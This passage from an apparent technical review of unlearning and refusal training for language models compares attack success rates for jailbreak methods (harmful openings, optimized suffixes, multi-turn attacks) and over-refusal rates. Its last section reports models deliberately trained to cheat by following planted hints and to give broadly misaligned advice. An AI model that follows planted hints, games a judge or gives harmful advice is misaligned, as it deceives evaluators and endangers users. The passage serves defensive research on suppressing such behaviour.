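Unlearning made more difference against optimized suffixes, where the attack success rate was 0.143 with refusal training alone and 0.093 with DOOR, a reduction of about a third. This may be because refusal training generalizes less well to prompts unlike any in its training data, while the answers the attacker wants, which unlearning targets, stay the same.

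DOOR showed no such benefit against attacks spread over several turns. On Llama, the attack success rates were 0.511 for one method and 0.489 for the other, whether DOOR or refusal training alone. That is a difference of about two conversations in a test of only 94, too small to separate the methods. On Gemma, DOOR did slightly worse than refusal training alone, at 0.525 compared with 0.505. About half of these attacks still succeeded on both models, so neither refusal training nor the unlearning added to it solves the problem.

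The HellaSwag scores suggest that all four kinds of training reduced general ability only slightly, and that token weights recovered most of the loss. But a multiple-choice test can miss serious damage to a model's writing, as Gu and colleagues found with SimNPO.

In an appendix, Zhao et al. replaced NPO with raw gradient ascent. General ability deteriorated and the model produced gibberish. The stability of the main results therefore depends on NPO's push weakening during training.

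### How often the models refuse harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would resist every attack in the table, so Zhao et al. checked for excessive refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. They report a surprisingly high refusal rate of about 41 per cent before any of their training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, report 2 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and 5 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

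The figure may be higher because it includes correct refusals. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A model that refused 2 per cent of the safe prompts and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones would have an overall refusal rate of 0.41. If Zhao et al. counted refusals of both kinds of prompt, a small change in their figure could mean either better safety or worse overcaution.

In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's own test of W-DOOR on Gemma, the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 2 to 9 per cent. They also found much weaker protection than the original results suggest. Across ten kinds of attack that alter only the prompt, with 440 prompts each, the average attack success rate fell from 41.6 to 35.4 per cent. W-DOOR helped more against attacks on the model's internals, but the effect varied. It cut the success score from 0.50 to 0.19 for one method of disabling safety-related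 neurons, but only from 0.71 to 0.62 for another.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko were promoting a rival method, though they used the original paper's settings for W-DOOR. Their method trains with DPO while gradually switching off the neurons that the model relies on most for refusals. It cut the average success rate of the ten prompt attacks to 13.2 per cent and refused 4 per cent of harmless prompts. They also tested ordinary DPO, with no neurons switched off. It scored 0.52 on the second neuron attack, better than W-DOOR's 0.62, and refused 7 per cent of harmless prompts. This counts against the idea that separating DPO's halves always makes a model safer, although the training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the losses.

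### The same three losses without harmful openings

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), who are not the group that introduced NPO, had already tested a similar three-part loss, Safe Unlearning, in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. It combines an NPO-type loss on harmful answers with descent on refusals and on ordinary conversations. The main difference from DOOR is that in Safe Unlearning the refusals always come at the start of the response.

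The training set had only 100 harmful questions and 1,000 ordinary conversations. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and a model without safety training wrote the harmful answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues included no attack prompts in training and tested the models on 100 new harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of attacks with a harmful opening that succeeded on those questions and the percentage of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused.

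| Training | Attack success, Mistral 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless refused, Mistral 7B | Harmless refused, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 92 | 87 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Refusals | 85 | 88 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| DPO, larger β | 0 | 12 | 17.6 | 8.8 |
| DPO, smaller β | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 35.6 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 29.6 |

Here refusal training alone gave almost no protection against harmful openings, whereas in Zhao et al.'s experiment it provided nearly all of the protection. The most likely reason is that Zhao et al. trained the model to refuse after such openings. Unlearning adds little when the refusal training already covers the situation an attacker will create, but when it doesn't, adding unlearning can turn almost complete failure into almost complete success.

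The contrast was similar for optimised suffixes, which succeeded 84 per cent of the time on Mistral after refusal training and 5 per cent after Safe Unlearning. On Llama, the rates were 68 and 4 per cent.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain this by looking at the models' hidden states. Adding an attack to a harmful question moves its representation far from that of the original, so a model trained to recognize harmful questions may no longer recognize it. The representations of harmful answers stay close together, so lowering the probability of some answers affects many others, including answers to questions outside the training set. In one such answer, about hiring a killer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004.

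They call this spread a ripple effect, and it could remove harmless knowledge too. They wrote 100 harmless questions that drew on related information, such as how a city's water supply works, and Llama still gave useful answers to 97 per cent of them and Mistral to 99 per cent. On XSTest, however, Llama refused nearly 30 per cent of the harmless prompts after Safe Unlearning, seven times as many as before. Most of the knowledge may therefore survive, but the model refuses too readily.

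The two DPO rows show the effect of the shared factor. With a smaller β, the factor fades only after the gap has grown much wider, so training lowers the probability of harmful answers further. Mistral's perplexity on unseen answers rose to about 40 with the larger β and about 17 million with the smaller one. The smaller β stopped about as many attacks as Safe Unlearning, but it made Mistral refuse more than three times as many harmless prompts. On Llama the difference was much smaller, and a developer might close it by choosing another value of β.

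Zhang, Yang and colleagues also removed the other terms one at a time. Without the refusal term, both models answered harmful questions with repetitive nonsense, such as the word "user" over and over, even with an NPO-like unlearning loss and the retain term. Without the retain term, general performance fell substantially. This is some of the best evidence for using a preferred response with unlearning, because the models needed the refusal term to reply readably to harmful prompts, even when the retain set kept them usable on ordinary ones.

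### Where the generalization runs out

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reported less favourable results for unlearning from a list of harmful examples. This baseline reduced attack success to nearly zero on the kinds of question listed, but it generalized poorly to attack prompts. DPO usually reduced attack success to 5 to 10 per cent. The paper's own method did better than both by making the model forget almost everything outside a chosen domain. That might suit a narrow medical assistant, but it would remove most of what people use a general chatbot for.

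Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found limits to the ripple effect. After Safe Unlearning, one attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt still succeeded on 26 per cent of unseen questions with Mistral and 15 per cent with Llama. Many of the failures were open-ended requests, such as for an article claiming that disabled people burden the economy. Guides to making a particular weapon tend to share the same steps, so unlearning one weakens the others, but two articles defending the same prejudice can use entirely different arguments. Harm that depends on context is also hard to remove this way, because the same answer may be acceptable for one user and dangerous for another.

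## Setting the balance between the two objectives

A developer who combines ascent and descent has to choose the weight of each loss, the size, number and order of the steps, the retention loss, and the data. Settings that work on one model can leave another unchanged or ruin it, so several recent methods use the gradients to set the balance during training.

### Loss weights

Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, trained five models to forget 10 per cent of *TOFU*'s fictitious authors. For gradient difference, they split a total weight of 1 between forgetting and retention. The table shows how closely each model's answers matched the original text after unlearning, for the authors it should forget and for those it should keep. Every model scored about 1 before unlearning. The last two columns show results for NGDiff, their proposed method, which recalculates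 the weights at every step.

| Model | 0.9 on retention: forget | 0.9 on retention: keep | 0.5 on retention: forget | 0.5 on retention: keep | NGDiff: forget | NGDiff: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
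| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With 0.9 of the weight on retention, Falcon-1B and GPT2-XL lost nearly everything they were meant to forget, but also much of what they were meant to keep. Phi-1.5, a model of similar size, still reproduced most of the text it was meant to forget. Equal weights on the two objectives barely changed Mistral 7B, but Llama 2 7B lost two-thirds of its score on the authors it was meant to remember.

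Published settings vary just as widely.

| Study | Forget loss | Weights | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Gradient ascent | Ascent 0.05 to 2, KL penalty 0.5 or 1 | Learning rate 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> or 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> on OPT-1.3B |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | NPO | Retention 5 to forget half of the authors, 12 to forget 90 per cent | Ten passes through the forget set |
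| Zhao et al. | NPO with refusals | Alignment 0.2, retention 0.8 | Refusals follow partly written harmful answers |
| He and colleagues | Gradient ascent | Retention 5 | Learning rate 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Jin and colleagues | Gradient ascent | Retention 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, forgetting the rest | Learning rate 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup>, 15 passes |

These weights don't transfer because each multiplies a gradient whose size depends on the set-up. If one developer averages the forget loss over a 200-token guide and another sums it, the second's forget gradient is 200 times as large, so the same weight has a very different effect. The gradient's size also depends on the probability the model already assigns to the response.

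The effect of the loss weights also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Multiplying every loss weight by ten therefore has almost no effect under Adam, whereas under plain gradient descent it makes every step ten times as long. Under Adam, loss weights of 0.2 and 0.8 have practically the same effect as 1 and 4.

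### One step under four rules

A model with two weights is enough to compare the main ways of combining the gradients. Suppose the forget gradient is (6, 8), with length 10, and the retain gradient is (0.96, −0.28), with length 1. Their dot product is 3.52, so ascent on the forget set also harms the retained answers. The table gives the first-order change in each loss at a learning rate of 1.

| Rule | Change in the weights | Forget loss | Retain loss |
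|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract one gradient from the other | (5.04, 8.28) | +96.48 | +2.52 |
| Normalise both gradients, then subtract | (−0.36, 1.08) | +6.48 | −0.65 |
| Remove the conflicting part of the ascent step | (2.62, 8.99) | +87.61 | 0 |
| Update only the weights on which both objectives agree | (0, 8) | +64.00 | −2.24 |

Subtracting the forget loss from the retain loss without weighting either one makes the retained answers worse, because the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient. Ascent on the forget set raises the retain loss by 3.52, while descent on the retain set lowers it by only 1.

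Normalising makes both gradients equally long, so the retain loss now falls by 0.65. The forget loss rises much less than under the other rules, mainly because the step is about eight times shorter. When the weights move the same distance under both rules, normalising raises the forget loss by 5.7 and lowers the retain loss by 0.57, while updating only the agreed weights raises the forget loss by 8.0 and lowers the retain loss by 0.28. Neither rule is better in general, because normalising favours retention and updating only the agreed weights favours forgetting.

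A fixed weight could also have worked. The condition given earlier for improving both losses requires a retain weight between 3.52 and 28.4 times the ascent weight. Normalising the gradients is equivalent to setting this ratio to 10, the geometric mean of the two limits. Normalising always gives this mean when the dot product is positive, because the mean then equals the ratio of the gradients' lengths. Its advantage over a fixed weight is that the ratio adjusts as the gradients change.

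### Normalising the gradients

NGDiff uses the second rule:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\frac{\mathbf{g}_r}{\|\mathbf{g}_r\|} - \frac{\mathbf{g}_f}{\|\mathbf{g}_f\|}\right)$$

If φ is the angle between the two gradients, the first-order changes are

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx -\eta\,\|\mathbf{g}_r\|(1-\cos\varphi), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{forget}} \approx \eta\,\|\mathbf{g}_f\|(1-\cos\varphi)$$

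Since cos φ is at most 1, a small enough step never worsens either loss. If the gradients point in the same direction, the update is zero. Jin and colleagues prove this guarantee for plain gradient steps, but they used Adam in their experiments, so it doesn't strictly apply to those results.

The result also holds only for small steps, so NGDiff sets its learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss at the current weights and at points slightly ahead and behind, fits a parabola through the three values, and uses the learning rate at the parabola's minimum. The fit leaves out the forget loss, which has no maximum. The extra measurements add about 7 per cent to the computation.

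The learning rate had a large effect. On Phi-1.5, NGDiff failed to unlearn at a fixed rate of 10<sup>−5</sup>, while a rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> cut its score on the retained authors to about half. The automatic rate raised that score to 0.75, compared with 0.61 under manual tuning. It did not help ordinary gradient difference, whose score at equal weights fell from 0.31 to 0.03.

NGDiff has the best overall balance in the *TOFU* results, but utility was measured on the same retain set used in training, so the score is weak evidence about other abilities. The method also failed on two small models trained to forget news articles, with utility falling from 0.37 to 0.001 on Phi-1.5 and from 0.39 to 0.025 on Falcon-1B. These results, from Jin and colleagues' own table, contradict their statement that NGDiff "still performs well" on these models.

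Normalising the gradients does not give ascent a stopping point either. It prevents a growing forget gradient from dominating the update, but the normalised forget gradient stays the same size however unlikely the unwanted response becomes. Normalising would also undo NPO's main safeguard, a factor that shrinks the gradient as the unwanted response becomes less likely, because dividing a single response's gradient by its norm cancels that factor. A developer who normalises NPO therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop.

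### Removing the conflict

The third rule subtracts from the forget gradient the part that lies along the retain gradient:

$$\bar{\mathbf{g}}_f = \mathbf{g}_f - \frac{\mathbf{g}_f\cdot\mathbf{g}_r}{\|\mathbf{g}_r\|^2}\,\mathbf{g}_r$$

Gradient ascent along the component of the forget gradient orthogonal to the retain gradient leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found that this was not enough to prevent collapse in image generators.

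They began with a small model that draws handwritten digits and tried to make it stop drawing 1s. They alternated ascent on the 1s with descent on the other digits, using the same step size for both, and after 49 updates the model could no longer draw any digit. Fewer than 2 per cent of its images were 1s after about five updates, so the later updates had almost no 1s left to remove. The same method made a model that generates human faces produce blank white images.

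Projecting the ascent step also destroyed the digits at a learning rate of 10<sup>−3</sup>. At 10<sup>−5</sup>, the digits survived but could look quite different from the original model's. A first-order calculation cannot rule this out, because the retain loss is curved, and many steps in a direction that is safe to first order can still increase it.

Mandal and Gottwald had more success when they projected the retain gradient instead. They trained on the retained digits by gradient descent, removing any part of each step that would change the forget loss. In the two-weight example, this moves the weights by (−0.75, 0.56), which lowers the retain loss by 0.88 and leaves the forget loss unchanged to first order. The model still forgets the 1s because training keeps changing it to fit the other digits, and the projection prevents that training from reinforcing the 1s.

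Their main method, UNO, also has no explicit ascent term. It adds a penalty to the retain loss that pushes the two gradients towards a right angle:

$$L_{\text{UNO}} = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\cos^2\varphi$$

Here φ is again the angle between the gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which vanishes at a right angle.

The table compares the methods on the digits. The image score measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The original model scored 20.7.

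| Method | Image score | Seconds until under 2% were 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 612.3 | 0.024 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 266.9 | 0.025 |
| Descent with the forget direction removed | 23.0 | 1.016 |
| UNO | 21.8 | 0.055 |

UNO was nearly 20 times as fast as projected descent, even though each of its steps took about three times as long. The results are good evidence for avoiding explicit ascent when the unwanted material forms a clear category. However, Mandal and Gottwald tested only image models, and a harmful answer has far more in common with harmless answers than the digit 1 has with the digit 8.

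### Updating only the weights that agree

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the fourth rule in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* and call it Disruption Masking. For each weight, they compare the signs of the unlearning and retain updates, and skip the weight if the signs differ. In the two-weight example, ascent would raise both weights, but retention would lower the first and raise the second, so only the second changes.

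Every update that the method keeps lowers the loss on the retained data to first order, so the method avoids damage instead of repairing it afterwards. However, it does not account for how strongly the objectives disagree. It discards the whole unlearning update for a weight if the retain gradient has a conflicting sign, even when that gradient is close to zero.

The sign of a retain gradient computed from one batch is unreliable, so MUDMAN uses a running average of retain gradients over many batches. Sondej and colleagues tried the same averaging for the forget gradient and found it unnecessary. Knowing which weights the retained abilities depend on mattered more than knowing exactly which weights supported the unwanted ability.

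MUDMAN also calculates the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that keeps relearning the forget set, and it normalises that gradient. On a model of 14 million parameters, normalising raised the forget loss after relearning from 4.8 to 8.5. Sondej and colleagues normalise because their unlearning gradients shrank late in training, whereas Garg and colleagues saw gradients grow under gradient difference. The gradients probably shrank in MUDMAN because a copy that has just relearned the material assigns it high probability again, and ascent gradients are smallest when that probability is high.

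The MUDMAN paper tuned each method with its own automated search over hundreds of settings and rejected any run in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05. MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method for resisting relearning, by 40 per cent, and Disruption Masking accounted for most of the gain. The comparison omitted TAR's first stage to make it cleaner, so the 40 per cent figure may not apply to the full version of TAR.

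The main tests removed Python coding and knowledge of molecular biology from models with up to a billion parameters. In a smaller test on answers about animal cruelty, masking helped somewhat, but the choice of unlearning loss mattered more, and the relearning copy did not help. This test is closer to the problem of harmful responses, because cruelty is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge. Sondej and colleagues call the result only a partial success.

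### Step sizes and the order of updates

A simpler control is to take smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) set the ascent step to one-hundredth of the retain step on image classifiers. Tran and Woo measured the average gap from a retrained model across several accuracy scores and a privacy test. When the classifier had to forget a random 30 per cent of its training images, the gap was 0.024, compared with 0.050 for training on the retain set alone.

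The small ascent step made almost no difference when the classifier had to forget whole categories, which is closer to removing a harmful behaviour. The gap was 0.013 with ascent and 0.012 without it. Tran and Woo found that reducing ascent preserves accuracy but makes the forgotten data easier to relearn. They used Adam for the retain steps and plain gradient steps for ascent, so the sizes of the actual updates may not have had a ratio of 1 to 100. They leave language models to future work.

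The number of steps and the learning rate together determine how far the weights move. Ten times as many steps at a tenth of the rate move them roughly the same distance but give the developer ten times as many points at which to stop. The extra stopping points are useful because the useful part of a run can be very short, as with the 1s.

Developers can add both gradients in each update or alternate between them. If an ascent step comes first, the retain gradient at the new weights is approximately

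$$\mathbf{g}_r + \eta H_r\,\mathbf{g}_f$$

where *H*<sub>r</sub> is the Hessian of the retain loss. The second term lets the retain step respond to damage that ascent has just done, but it is tiny when η is small. Alternating after every batch is therefore nearly the same as updating jointly, whereas going through the whole forget set before touching the retain set gives the damage time to build up.

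Chen, Luo and Tang (2025) found in *YNU at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that a 1-billion-parameter model converged faster when training switched between the sets after every sample than when it processed each set in turn. Their method replaces ascent with descent on random tokens, so the result may not hold for ascent, where the order probably matters more.

### Experience from a shared task

Chen and colleagues were taking part in a competition in which 26 teams tried to remove selected documents from the language model OLMo. The documents included invented stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real training text. The organisers report in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that most systems struggled to remove the information fully while keeping the model useful.

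The table shows results on the 7-billion-parameter model. The task score covers both the documents to forget and those to keep, and the privacy score measures how hard it is to detect the training data. The final score is the average of the other three scores.

| System | Final score | Task | Privacy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 |
| Ascent and a KL penalty | 0.395 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 |
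| Gradient difference | 0.243 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 |
| NPO | 0.188 | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 |
| AILS-NTUA, first place | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| ZJUKLAB, second place | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| Chen and colleagues, third place | 0.470 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |

The final score can be high even when a model has collapsed. Gradient ascent reduced MMLU almost to the 0.25 expected from guessing and scored zero on the task, yet its final score was twice NPO's, because a model that has lost its capabilities also reveals little about its training data. A developer who selected checkpoints by this average could therefore choose a collapsed model.

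Several teams had trouble setting the balance. Chen and colleagues found that gradient ascent was highly sensitive to the learning rate and often destroyed the model's abilities. Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combined ascent with a KL penalty on the 1-billion-parameter model, which forgot effectively but lost utility. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports freezing some of the model's layers to protect its knowledge. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 0.964 on the task but cut the MMLU score by 46 per cent.

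That damage would have been hard to predict from the smaller model, on which the leading teams' MMLU scores were all between 0.24 and 0.27. Random guessing scores about 0.25, so these scores could hardly fall further, and a developer can't use the smaller model to check whether settings are safe for a larger one.

Other teams changed how they combined the objectives. *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes training a model jointly on an unlearning loss and an ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second-placed team avoided having to find the balance within a single run by training two specialised models and merging their weights into a more balanced one (*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, 2025). They also warn that privacy tests and word overlap alone cannot show whether unlearning has succeeded.

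### Retention loss and retain data

No retention loss has consistently worked best. Yao and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved normal performance better than cross-entropy. Ji and colleagues found the reverse in their longest *TOFU* runs. The competition baselines also favoured cross-entropy, since the KL penalty left MMLU no higher than ascent alone did. The KL penalty also adds computation because it requires the reference model's predictions for every retained token. The two losses produce gradients of different sizes, so a developer who switches between them must retune the weight.

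The retain set should match the forget set's format, as Yao and colleagues found. It should also include harmless prompts on nearby topics, where *How Hard Can It Be?* suggests damage is most likely. For the question about the neighbour's door, these prompts would ask for advice on replacing locks and on what to do when locked out of one's own home. MUDMAN averages retain gradients, which is another reason to use a large and varied retain set, even when the forget set is small.

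### Choosing and weighting the unwanted responses

Some unwanted responses do more harm than good in a forget set, especially the already unlikely "easy negatives" that *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) warns about. In the four-token example, the logit gradient has length 0.50 for A, which has a probability of 0.60, and 1.16 for D, which has a probability of 0.05. With equal weights, D therefore gets more than twice as large a push as A, even though it needs suppressing least.

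If the developer multiplies each gradient by the response's probability, A's gradient becomes 0.30 and D's becomes 0.06. For whole responses, the average log-probability per token is a more practical measure, because any long response has a tiny total probability. The developer can calculate this average before training and then drop or down-weight the least likely responses. Sampling harmful responses from the model itself also avoids most easy negatives.

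If the training also uses preferred responses, the developer can drop pairs whose two responses are too similar, as Razin and colleagues did. The developer can also restrict ascent to the tokens that carry the unwanted content, as Spracklen and colleagues did with invented package names.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the evaluation can distort the choice of substitute. Random tokens scored 0.952 on the competition task, while fluent substitutes written by another language model scored 0.632. They suspect that fluent text shares more words with the original, which makes the model trained on it appear to have forgotten less. Word overlap is the wrong test for harmful prompts, because a readable refusal is still the better target.

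### A tuning procedure

1. **Prepare the tests first.** Use harmful prompts outside the forget set, harmless prompts that resemble them, and tasks in which the model has to write. Gu and colleagues found a model that did well on multiple-choice tests but could hardly answer a question. Keep a second set of prompts for the final evaluation.

2. **Train on refusals alone.** In Zhao et al.'s main test, refusals placed after harmful openings provided nearly all of the protection. Add a forget term only if this baseline leaves a problem that matters.

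3. **Filter the forget set.** Remove or down-weight responses that the starting model finds very unlikely, since Ren and Sutherland showed that these cause the strongest squeezing.

4. **Measure the gradients before choosing weights.** Calculate the length of each gradient over several batches and start with the ratio that makes the weighted gradients equally long, as Jin and colleagues do at every step. If the weights are fixed, repeat the measurement during the run, because *How Hard Can It Be?* found that the dot product grows.

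5. **Test several learning rates in short runs.** Jin and colleagues saw a tenfold change turn a run that failed to unlearn into one that damaged the retained answers. Repeat these runs for each new model size, because the layer-freezing results show that a small model can hide the damage.

6. **Log more than the forget loss.** Yao and colleagues' model still gave harmful answers after its forget loss had passed 60. Track the rates of harmful answers, refusals, repetition and blank output, the size of the gradients, and the loss on retain data left out of training. Ji and colleagues saw that last loss rise as unlearning went on.

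7. **Stop at the target or at a damage limit, whichever comes first.** The target is an acceptable rate of harmful answers on new prompts. For damage, Sondej and colleagues' limit of 0.05 above the starting retain loss is a reasonable first choice. If the loss is an average per token, this allows perplexity to rise by about 5 per cent. Check every few steps at first, because Mandal and Gottwald's model met its target after about five.

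8. **Choose the checkpoint in two stages.** Save checkpoints often, since *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* found that utility can drop suddenly. Discard every checkpoint that exceeds the limit on any utility test, and then take the one with the fewest harmful answers among those left. Do not average the scores, because in the competition an average ranked a ruined model above a working one. Read samples from the chosen checkpoint before running the final evaluation, because Yao and colleagues' harmful rate counted blank answers as successes.

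## Comparison with other ways to suppress misbehaviour, and how long the effect lasts

Developers can also suppress a behaviour with ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, neither of which needs a forget set. He et al. compared both with gradient ascent on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, so they knew what each method had to remove. They then trained the treated models further to see how quickly the behaviour returned.

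### Two models trained to misbehave

He et al. trained two models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B, to cheat by following planted hints. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and a worked solution to each. They gave 80 per cent of the questions a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a line of grading code or a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. They then edited the solutions to these questions, adding a few sentences about noticing and following the hint and changing the final answer to the hinted option.

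The broadly harmful model is GPT-OSS-20B after training on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contain hidden security flaws. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, when a user complained of boredom, the model suggested expired medications. GPT-4o-mini rated 29.5 per cent of the trained model's answers to eight open-ended prompts as misaligned, up from 1.5 per cent before training.

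A developer who knows about the hints can write honest answers to hinted questions. The broadly harmful model has no such trigger, so He and colleagues used 500 general prompts with safe answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows each method's results on the cheating model.

| Method | Training |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning and the correct answer |
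| Gradient ascent | Ascent on 500 cheating responses, with five times the weight on descent for questions without hints |
| Prefix fine-tuning | Cheating responses cut off partway, then a corrective sentence and an honest solution |
| GRPO | Four sampled answers to each hinted question, with a reward of +1 for the correct option and −1 for the hinted one |
| PEARL | GRPO, plus sampled continuations of cheating responses cut off partway |

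PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, is the method that He and colleagues propose. It has four steps.

1. Sample 50 responses to each question from the cheating model, and store those that choose the hinted option.
2. Cut stored responses off at random points.
3. Let the model in training write several continuations from each cut, as well as answers from scratch.
4. Reward each continuation by its final answer, and update the model only on the tokens it wrote itself.

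Once a model mostly behaves well, it rarely starts to cheat in its own samples, so ordinary GRPO gives it little practice in recovering when it does. PEARL provides that practice, much like training a model to refuse after a harmful opening.

The ascent method is gradient difference, with no preferred term, so the comparison does not test the full three-term objective.

### Why the lowest exploit rate misleads

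He and colleagues tested each model on 200 new questions, with and without a hint. Their exploit rate is the share of the model's correct answers without a hint that change to the hinted wrong option when the hint is added. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for the suppression methods are averages over three runs.

| Training | GPT-OSS-20B: correct, no hint | GPT-OSS-20B: correct, hint | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: correct, no hint | Qwen3-4B: correct, hint | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate |
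|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Cheating model | 45.5 | 14.0 | 70.3 | 46.8 | 9.7 | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 51.1 | 5.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 | 31.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 56.8 | 48.5 | 8.4 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 50.8 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 1.3 | 74.8 |
| GRPO after fine-tuning | 56.0 | 48.6 | 7.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
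| PEARL | 58.7 | 55.4 | 2.0 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent did not reduce cheating enough. It left an exploit rate of 44.7 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for fine-tuning and 2.0 per cent for PEARL. The original model, which had not been trained to cheat, had an exploit rate of 26.1 per cent. The retain term was effective, since accuracy without hints returned almost to its original level.

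On Qwen3-4B, ascent had the lowest exploit rate, 0.6 per cent, but the model answered only 0.7 per cent of hinted questions correctly, or one or two out of 200. The exploit rate counts only switches to the hinted option, so a model that gives another wrong answer, or no answer, appears honest. Each question has four to ten options, so random guessing would get at least 10 per cent right. The model had therefore probably stopped giving readable answers when a question included a hint. He and colleagues note that ascent made the responses incoherent. Fine-tuning left a slightly higher exploit rate, 3.9 per cent, but the model answered 45.6 per cent of hinted questions correctly.

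The training data made this failure easy. Every forget example contained a hint and no retain example did, so the model could satisfy both loss terms by writing nonsense after hints and answering normally otherwise. Yao and colleagues had warned about the same shortcut in cases where forget and retain data differ in format. The cheating responses also consisted mostly of sound reasoning, with a few added sentences and a changed final answer, so gradient ascent on the whole response made the sound reasoning less likely too.

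Training on honest answers to hinted questions would have prevented the shortcut, because the model would have had to keep answering those questions. The comparison does not show whether gradient ascent would add anything to such training, but fine-tuning on honest answers alone already brought the exploit rate below 6 per cent on both models.

The single set of ascent settings that He and colleagues list for this task was too weak for one model and too strong for the other. Jin and colleagues saw the same result when they used fixed weights on *TOFU*.

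GRPO alone, like gradient ascent, was unstable. He and colleagues describe it as collapsing on Qwen3-4B, where accuracy without hints fell to 25.1 per cent and the exploit rate stayed at 74.8 per cent. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the samples. The cheating model answered only 9.7 per cent of hinted questions correctly. If each sample has that chance of being correct, about two-thirds of groups of four contain no correct answer.

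The reward may have made the collapse worse. GRPO gave −0.2 to wrong answers other than the hinted one. In a group with three hinted answers and one other wrong answer, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −0.2. GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so it reinforces the other wrong answer exactly as strongly as it would a lone correct answer. PEARL discarded these other wrong answers, so its advantage over GRPO on Qwen3-4B may not come only from the cut-off responses. A short round of fine-tuning before GRPO also prevented the collapse but reduced accuracy somewhat.

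He and colleagues also checked how often a model gave the correct final answer while its reasoning still pointed to the hinted answer. This happened in 33 per cent of the cheating model's correct answers to 30 hinted questions, and in at most 7 per cent after any of the suppression methods.

### Ascent on the broadly harmful model

He and colleagues tried ascent on two forget sets for the broadly harmful model. Ascent on the insecure code cut the share of misaligned answers from 29.5 to 4.3 per cent, close to the 3.8 per cent that fine-tuning on safe answers achieved. The judge's average alignment score, out of 100, was 79 after ascent and 81 after fine-tuning. This is the best result for ascent in the paper, even though the forget set contained only code and the test consisted of ordinary conversation.

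Ascent on the model's own misaligned answers failed, raising the rate slightly to 32.1 per cent and lowering the average score from 66 to 52. When He and colleagues then trained this model on 2,000 examples of insecure code, the rate dropped to 12.7 per cent and the score rose to 69. Training on insecure code should make a model worse, so much of the low score probably came from broken text that the further training repaired. Sampling the forget set from the model avoids very unlikely responses, which cause the strongest squeezing, but this result suggests that such sampling is not enough to make ascent safe.

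Reinforcement learning did better than either kind of ascent. GRPO left 0.25 per cent of answers misaligned and PEARL 0.13 per cent. After a short round of fine-tuning, the rates were 3.2 and 1.0 per cent. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the reward and the final scores, so a model could in principle have learned to score well with that judge specifically. He et al. therefore repeated the scoring with three other judges, and none rated more than 1.4 per cent of PEARL's answers as misaligned, even after further training.

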